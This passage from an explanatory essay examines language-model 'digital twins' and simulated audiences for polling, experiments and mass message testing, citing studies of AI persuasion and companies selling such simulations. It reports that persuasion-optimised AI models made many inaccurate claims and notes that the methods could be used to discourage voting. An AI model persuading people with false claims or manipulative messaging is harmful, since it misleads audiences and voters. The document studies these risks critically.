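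They also need to ask the 200 people the same question at about the same time, because the twins' error on one question does little to predict their error on another. The twins' data can't already include these people's answers, or the error among the 200 would look too small.

The same calculation in a different order shows how much the twins contribute:

50% + (60% − 58%) = 52%.

The estimate starts from what the 200 people said. The twins only indicate that these 200 were probably a little less inclined to say yes than the whole population, which raises the estimate by two points.

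Those two points improve the estimate only if the twins match their people closely enough. The margin of error from the 200 people alone is 6.9 points. If 170 of the 200 twins give the same answer as their person, the correction reduces the margin to 5.3 points. If only 120 do, the correction increases it to 8.7 points.

To avoid this, they can give the twins less weight when they match people poorly:

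estimate = 50% + w × (60% − 58%).

A weight of 1 gives the 52% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the twins. With 120 matches, the best weight is about 0.2, which gives 50.4% with a margin of 6.8 points. This is barely better than using no twins. Statisticians call this family of methods prediction-powered inference.

Adding more twins helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited twins and the best weight on their answers, a study of n people can be at most as precise as a study of n ÷ (1 − r²) people without twins, where r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

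| Correlation between twins and people | Number of people that 200 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

The average correlation in the Columbia study was about 0.2. If a pollster had already interviewed 200 people, simulating all eight billion people with twins of that quality would add as much information as eight more interviews.

Researchers can correct an experiment in the same way, by running it on both a small human sample and a large simulated one. David Broska, a Stanford sociologist, recommends first running a pilot study with both to estimate how many people and how many simulated answers the full study needs. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when several such corrections improve precision and provides software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. Zhu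 and colleagues tried a correction on their foreign policy experiments, using human samples that overrepresented certain groups. Adding the model's predictions only sometimes improved the estimates.

### The case against replacing participants

All of these uses keep some people in the study. Replacing everyone with simulations would save more money, but van Loon and Kanopka conclude from earlier tests that simulated answers are too unreliable for this. Bickley also opposes it, and Broska told Miller that an experiment on human behaviour "needs to ground out in human data."

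New events are one reason simulated forecasts can fail. A model trained before 2020 would have had no data on how Americans would divide over face masks. Researchers can put a summary of the news into the prompt, but people's reactions also depend on what their friends and party leaders say over the following weeks, which nobody can summarise in advance. Decision-makers tend to commission research when something has changed, so this problem affects many of the studies they would most like to simulate.

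Some groups also appear too rarely in the data. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's forecasts were fairly accurate across American demographic groups, but somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants. Fine-tuning on SocSci210 reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups by only 10.6%. Both archives contain only American experiments, so they can't be used to test how well the forecasts would work in Nigeria or Indonesia. A small sample of real people can correct the estimated average for a whole country, but not the estimate for a minority with only three people in the sample.

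Simulated people also vary too little. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) repeated 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5 but could not analyse six of them because the model gave nearly the same answer every time. Newer models do better, but the problem remains. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that simulated respondents make some answers look almost universal and exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Peng and colleagues found both problems in their twins.

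Researchers can recover some of the variety. Nicole Meister, a Stanford graduate student, got more realistic distributions by asking a model to give 30 people's answers at once, and even better ones by showing it how a group had answered a related question. The second method worked well for opinions, because someone who distrusts self-driving cars probably distrusts other technology. It worked less well for tastes, because someone who likes war novels may or may not like mysteries.

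A lack of variety in a model's answers can look like accuracy. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But suppose 70% of people prefer one story. Two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always picks the more popular story will agree with 70% of people, without knowing anything about the person it is predicting. The paper presents the method as a complement to existing ones.

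The most important scientific objection is that a model may repeat the findings in its training text. An experiment is worth running because the result might differ from what everyone expects, and the model's forecast reflects those expectations. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model correctly predicted 78% of conclusions from experiments in real-world settings. Its accuracy was close to zero on 18% of the conclusions, and therefore about 95% on the rest. It did worst on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms.

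Anthis and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Jacy Anthis told Miller that researchers can already reduce bias and models' tendency to give agreeable answers, for example by fine-tuning models for simulation instead of using chat assistants. But he expects that making simulations work for new populations and large groups will be harder, and thinks it may require a general theory of how language models work.

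Bickley also warns that companies can change or withdraw a commercial model at any time, after which nobody can repeat the research that used it. Open models largely solve this problem because anyone can keep a copy. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that open models' forecasts also correlated strongly with the real effects.

### Karnofsky's digital people

These objections apply to predictions of what people would do, but would not apply to an exact copy of a person. In his 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined computer simulations detailed enough to think and act just as the original person would. He argued that such copies would transform social science, which has advanced more slowly than physics or biology largely because clean experiments on people are difficult.

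His example is meditation. A randomised trial of its effects needs many participants, because people differ so much that a small effect is hard to detect. With digital people, someone could make a copy that meditates for several years, perhaps at high speed, and compare it with a copy that doesn't. Both copies would start as the same person, so a lasting difference would be much easier to attribute to meditation. Social scientists could also pay a few people to let their copies try different cities, schools or ways of life.

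Researchers can also run the same digital twin twice, once with a message and once without. This removes the differences between participants, as Karnofsky's copies would, but the twin's reaction still comes from a language model trained mostly on text about other people. If researchers tell a twin that it has meditated for five years, it will generate what someone like its person would plausibly say after five years of meditation, even though it hasn't meditated. If meditation has an effect that nobody has written about, a copy could reveal it, but the twin could produce it only by accident.

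More interviews would not turn a twin into such a copy, because people cannot report how their own memory, attention and moods work in enough detail for anyone to reconstruct them. Karnofsky had in mind something closer to a brain simulation, which nobody knows how to build for a human.

Experiments could also harm an exact copy of a person, though they probably can't harm today's digital twins. Karnofsky believes that digital people would be conscious and should have human rights. If researchers sent a copy of a child to a bad school to measure how much the school harms the child, they would not avoid the harm, because the copy would suffer it too.

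## Persuasion: testing messages on copies of the audience

Joon Sung Park told Latent Space that most decision-makers who come to Simile are asking "how can we shape the future?" rather than looking for a forecast. Hearing that sales will collapse in two quarters does little for a company unless it knows what to do now to prevent that. The answer often involves persuading people, and a company can try thousands of messages on a simulated audience before any real person sees them.

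The user writes many candidate messages or has a language model write them. The user then predicts each message's effect the same way they would predict the result of a survey experiment, and publishes the message with the largest predicted effect.

Health agencies could test messages on simulated audiences when an emergency leaves no time for focus groups. *PHORECAST* (2025) provides a dataset for this purpose that links real people's profiles to their reactions to public health campaigns. An advertiser would follow the same steps, and so would someone who wanted to frighten voters into staying home.

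Political campaigns already test messages on real people. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 respondents. Campaigns have good reason to test, because experience is a poor guide to what works. In a study described in Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), professionals predicted the effects of 172 campaign messages no better than ordinary people did. The 146 experiments compared only about four adverts each on average, whereas a simulation could compare thousands.

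### What the best of a thousand messages is worth

Suppose the real effects of a set of messages follow a bell curve, and someone picks the message that scores highest in a simulation. On average, its real effect will exceed that of a randomly chosen message by

gain = r × E(N) × s

Here r is the correlation between simulated and real effects, s is the standard deviation of the real effects across messages, and E(N) is how many standard deviations the highest of N random draws typically lies above the average.

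| Number of messages, N | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E(N) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

With r = 0.3, the message that scores best among 1,000 in simulation beats the average message by 0.3 × 3.24 = 0.97 standard deviations. The best of only ten messages, tested perfectly on real people, beats it by 1.54. If messages raise support for a policy by two points on average, with a standard deviation of one point, the message picked by simulation would raise it by about 3.0 points and the one picked by the human test by about 3.5.

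The two methods are equally good when r is 1.54 ÷ 3.24, or about 0.48. A simulator with that r would pick the better of two random messages about two times in three, and one with an r of 0.3 would do so about three times in five.

Testing more messages does little to make up for a weak simulator. With r = 0.3, it would take roughly four million messages to match the perfect test of ten. Each extra message helps far more when the simulator is strong, so access to one could become a real advantage in an election or a market.

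But human tests are noisy. The adverts in the campaign archive had roughly 800 respondents each. If each respondent answers one yes-or-no question and opinion is evenly split, chance typically moves an advert's result by about 1.8 points. When the adverts' real effects differ by only about one point, the measured effects correlate with the real ones at 0.49. Choosing the advert that tests best out of ten then gains 0.76 standard deviations, less than the 0.97 gained with the weak simulator. Campaigns can reduce this noise by asking more people, or by asking the same people before and after they see the advert.

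Combining simulation and human testing works better than using either alone. The next table shows the gains, in standard deviations, when the user simulates 1,000 messages and then runs a perfect human test of the ten highest scorers.

| Correlation r | Simulation only | Simulation, then human test of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
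| 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Even a weak simulator is therefore useful for drawing up a shortlist of messages to test on people. With a strong one, a campaign could skip the human test and still do well, which would suit anyone who does not want real people to see the rejected messages.

These figures are probably optimistic. Messages from the same language model tend to be similar, which makes s small. A search through 1,000 messages will also find those that score well because of the simulator's quirks. The untrained model in Jung and An's headline tests favoured headlines phrased as questions, which readers clicked less, so its top ten could easily have been full of them.

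### How much comes from tailoring

Many people worry that AI will work out what persuades each person and tailor its messages to them. The best evidence on this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

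The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
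| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |

Tailoring messages to individuals contributed least. The researchers put participants' opinions and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included such information, and used it to choose replies, but none of these methods added more than one point. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) cites three earlier studies that found no significant difference between targeted and untargeted messages. Targeted messages also rarely beat the single message that works best across the whole population.

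For someone who wants to persuade a country, a simulation seems more useful for finding one strong message than for writing millions of personalized ones, because finding a single message requires only accurate averages.

This conclusion could change with better data. The models in the *Science* study received a participant's opinion, a short explanation of it and at most nine facts such as age and party. A two-hour interview would give them much more. Tailoring also requires the simulator to predict accurately how people differ. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a comparison in which 48% of the statistical relationships in simulated survey data differed significantly from those in the human data. Of these, 32% pointed in the wrong direction. A campaign that relied on such data could send a group a message that puts it off.

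### Choosing each reply by its predicted effect

The *Science* study also tested selection directly. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, this "reward model" scored them, and the participant received the one with the highest score.

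Selection added 2.32 points for open models but only 0.63 for commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much, which corresponds to a small s in the formula. Selection raised a small Llama model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

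Selection also reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The instruction to use facts had a larger effect, lowering the share from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

The falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models seem to make more errors as a side effect of packing in more claims. A health agency that picks messages only by their predicted effect could therefore publish false claims unintentionally, so it would need to check the facts separately.

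### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

A simulation that ranks messages by their effect on opinions may be of little use to someone who wants people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on neutral subjects.

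How much a version changed opinions was only weakly related to how many signatures it collected. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised signing by 23.7 points.

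With so few versions to compare, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. If it is 0.05, then even with a simulator that predicts effects on opinion perfectly, the message it ranks highest out of 1,000 would gain only 0.05 × 3.24 = 0.16 standard deviations in signatures. The r in the formula therefore has to measure how well the simulator predicts the outcome the user cares about.

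The mismatch arose partly because opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that wants to get its own supporters to vote therefore needs to simulate different people from one that wants to win over opponents.

AI can also raise more money than professional fundraisers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation with a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

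In the same project, AI moved political opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI's advantage came largely from writing more. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers earlier studies, found no clear overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, and results depended heavily on the setting.

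Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change an election months away, but one in the final week, or many over a year, might matter.

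All these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. Few people will spend ten minutes discussing nuclear disarmament with a chatbot outside such a study. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more than quality. Improving a message through simulation does not ensure that anyone will read it.

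### Tests on headlines, adverts and health messages

The ideal test of message selection would use digital twins to choose a message, then measure what real people do after receiving it. The closest studies each do part of this.

Jung and An's headline tests measure real behaviour, but they chose pairs in which one headline clearly did better. Picking the winner from a whole set is harder. Their best model, trained on past clicks, found the winner 47% of the time in sets of about four headlines, compared with roughly a quarter for random guessing. In an earlier study they cite, GPT-4o picked the more popular of two tweets from the same brand 60–62% of the time, while a smaller model trained on like counts did so 76–81% of the time.

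*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (2026) found that a panel of ten invented readers ranked headlines from the same Upworthy archive less accurately than a single generic reader did, with the same number of scores for each. The panel's short profiles are much less detailed than Simile's interviews, but the result shows that a simulated audience can seem more realistic than a plain question to a language model and still be worse at choosing headlines.

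Meta has run the largest test in a real market. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on past adverts that differed only in their text, to predict which wording would get more clicks. They then used its scores to train a language model that suggests new versions of advertisers' texts. For ten weeks in 2024, about 35,000 American advertisers received suggestions either from this model or from one trained only to imitate good adverts.

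Advertisers with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view, for example a rise from 3.0% to 3.2%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. The gain is small but worth a lot to a company that sells as much advertising as Meta. The model did not simulate individuals, and the study measured clicks rather than purchases.

Digital twins chose the messages in a study of smokers. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 young Americans who wanted to quit. Each had rated ten messages, such as suggestions for coping with a craving. The researchers gave a language model each person's profile and seven of their ratings, and asked it to predict the other three.

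The best twins predicted 45–49% of ratings exactly on a five-point scale, compared with at most 39% for models without the person's earlier ratings. People also rated the messages the twins selected higher than randomly chosen ones, and less than half a point below the best possible selection. But some people rate almost everything highly, and a twin can learn that from seven ratings without capturing why a message appeals to them. The study did not give those ratings to the conventional programs, so comparing them with the twins cannot show how much the language model contributed.

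The smokers also rated how helpful a message seemed, and nobody measured whether they smoked less. The petition results are a reason to be careful about treating ratings as a substitute for measured behavior.

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) found that simulations also overstated the effects of conversations promoting environmentally friendly behaviour. A ministry could therefore correctly identify the best of 1,000 campaigns and still pay for one that isn't worth running.

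### Artificial Societies, Aaru and Simile

Companies already sell this kind of testing. Artificial Societies, founded in London in 2024, simulates audiences such as investors, buyers and "policy influencers" for marketing and communications teams. It has more than 2.5 million profiles and says its latest product has delivered over 18 million responses. The founders also simulated a network of 1,000 venture capitalists and used it to test the pitch that raised their first funding, but nobody knows how an untested pitch would have done.

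The company's co-founder James He explained the method in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). The company models its simulated people on real individuals and records how they are connected. It first measures what they think of a subject, then compares how different messages change their views. The system imposes trends on the group rather than letting the agents influence one another freely, because language models have learned from the internet, where people interact differently than they do in person. This may prevent some of the errors that arise when agents talk among themselves, but a message's predicted spread then depends on whether the company has chosen the right trends.

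Artificial Societies advertises "95% distribution accuracy against human self-replication". The wording suggests that the company compares the share of people giving each answer, and adjusts for how consistently people give the same answers when asked again. A system could score well on this measure and still rank messages badly, because the effects of messages often differ by only a percentage point or two. Customers would learn more from the correlation between the predicted and real effects of messages.

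Simile's competitor Aaru works with political campaigners, according to Shaastra. Huxiu reports that Aaru builds simulated populations quickly from public and licensed data and is worth almost $1 billion. Aaru's forecast of the 2024 presidential election was wrong, but election forecasts are a poor test of whether the company can choose messages. An error that affects all of a candidate's adverts equally does not change their ranking, and a correct forecast would not show that Aaru can tell a good advert from a bad one. To show that it can, Aaru could publish its rankings before a campaign tests the same adverts on people.

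Simile has largely stayed out of politics so far. Park told Latent Space that there was certainly demand, but that "we have not worked deeply with politics". He wants to develop guardrails before serving that market, and did not say what they would be. Political work is also hard to separate from corporate work. An energy company that tests adverts opposing a carbon tax is an ordinary corporate customer, but its adverts could affect an election.

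In a 2024 talk, Simile's co-founder Michael Bernstein called tailored persuasion one of the biggest risks of generative AI, according to a student newspaper report (Tiwari, 2024, *A "more human" AI*). Experiments since then suggest that tailoring adds little so far. Mass testing to find the best message for everyone looks like the more immediate danger, and Simile's technology is well suited to it.

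### Consent to being copied

The people Simile recruits agree to have a digital twin, but Park also described other sources of data. Some customers give Simile "a glimpse of the behaviors that their users exhibit", and he listed purchase records and data scraped from the web as useful for modelling people. A shopper who accepted a store's terms years ago has not meaningfully agreed to have a simulated copy of themselves used to test adverts.

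People may not know that a company has built copies of them from their public posts. Artificial Societies, for example, used to offer a tool that simulated a user's LinkedIn audience so the user could test posts on it. Users chose to do this, but their contacts may never have heard of the tool. People can't correct a copy or ask the company to delete it if they don't know it exists.

In the Stanford HAI brief, Simile's founders and their colleagues warn that twins could harm people's privacy and reputations, because they hold sensitive data and can imitate a person. A twin built from a long interview could reveal the person's illness, or make an offensive remark that others attribute to them. The brief calls on policymakers and researchers to work out suitable consent and monitoring.

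Even full consent has limits, because a twin will answer questions that the person it simulates might have refused. A member of a focus group, by contrast, can walk out when the client starts testing scare stories about immigrants. It would help to ask people which subjects and customers they accept and to let them withdraw their twin.

Consent from the people a company copies also does nothing to protect the people who receive the message. Copies of a thousand volunteers can be enough to find the wording that works best on millions of others who never agreed to anything. Protecting that audience requires separate rules about how others may use the results.

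### Laws and safeguards

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis for using data about an identifiable person, which would include building a twin of them. Political opinions have extra protection, though less if the person has clearly made them public. The regulation does not cover invented profiles, because they describe nobody in particular.

Since October 2025, another EU regulation has required advertisers to get a person's explicit consent before using their personal data to target political adverts online. It also bans targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data such as political opinions. These rules restrict how advertisers choose who sees an advert, so they would not stop a party from finding its best message on a synthetic population and showing it to everyone.

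The EU's AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It classes systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, but exempts those whose output voters do not see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. A company whose simulator shows its rankings only to campaign staff could try to claim that exemption. These rules protect people in the EU, but most of the customers Simile has named are American.

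Some proposed safeguards would help the audience directly. Bernstein wants agents to disclose that they are artificial, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Training people to resist persuasion may do more. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training, and found that it cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. The result was barely statistically significant, and the exercise could also make people resist good advice about vaccines or smoking.

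People are poor at spotting false claims during a conversation. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants' sense of being lied to had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. The people who build and use these systems therefore bear most of the responsibility for accuracy.

Companies that sell simulations are well placed to prevent misuse, because they can see a customer's goal, audience and draft messages before the public does. They could refuse to test false claims, such as a wrong closing time for a polling station, and keep records for an outside auditor. But these safeguards only work for customers who need such a company. The small Llama model in the *Science* study became about as persuasive as a leading commercial model using a reward model and records of past conversations, and anyone who had those could do the same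 without asking permission.
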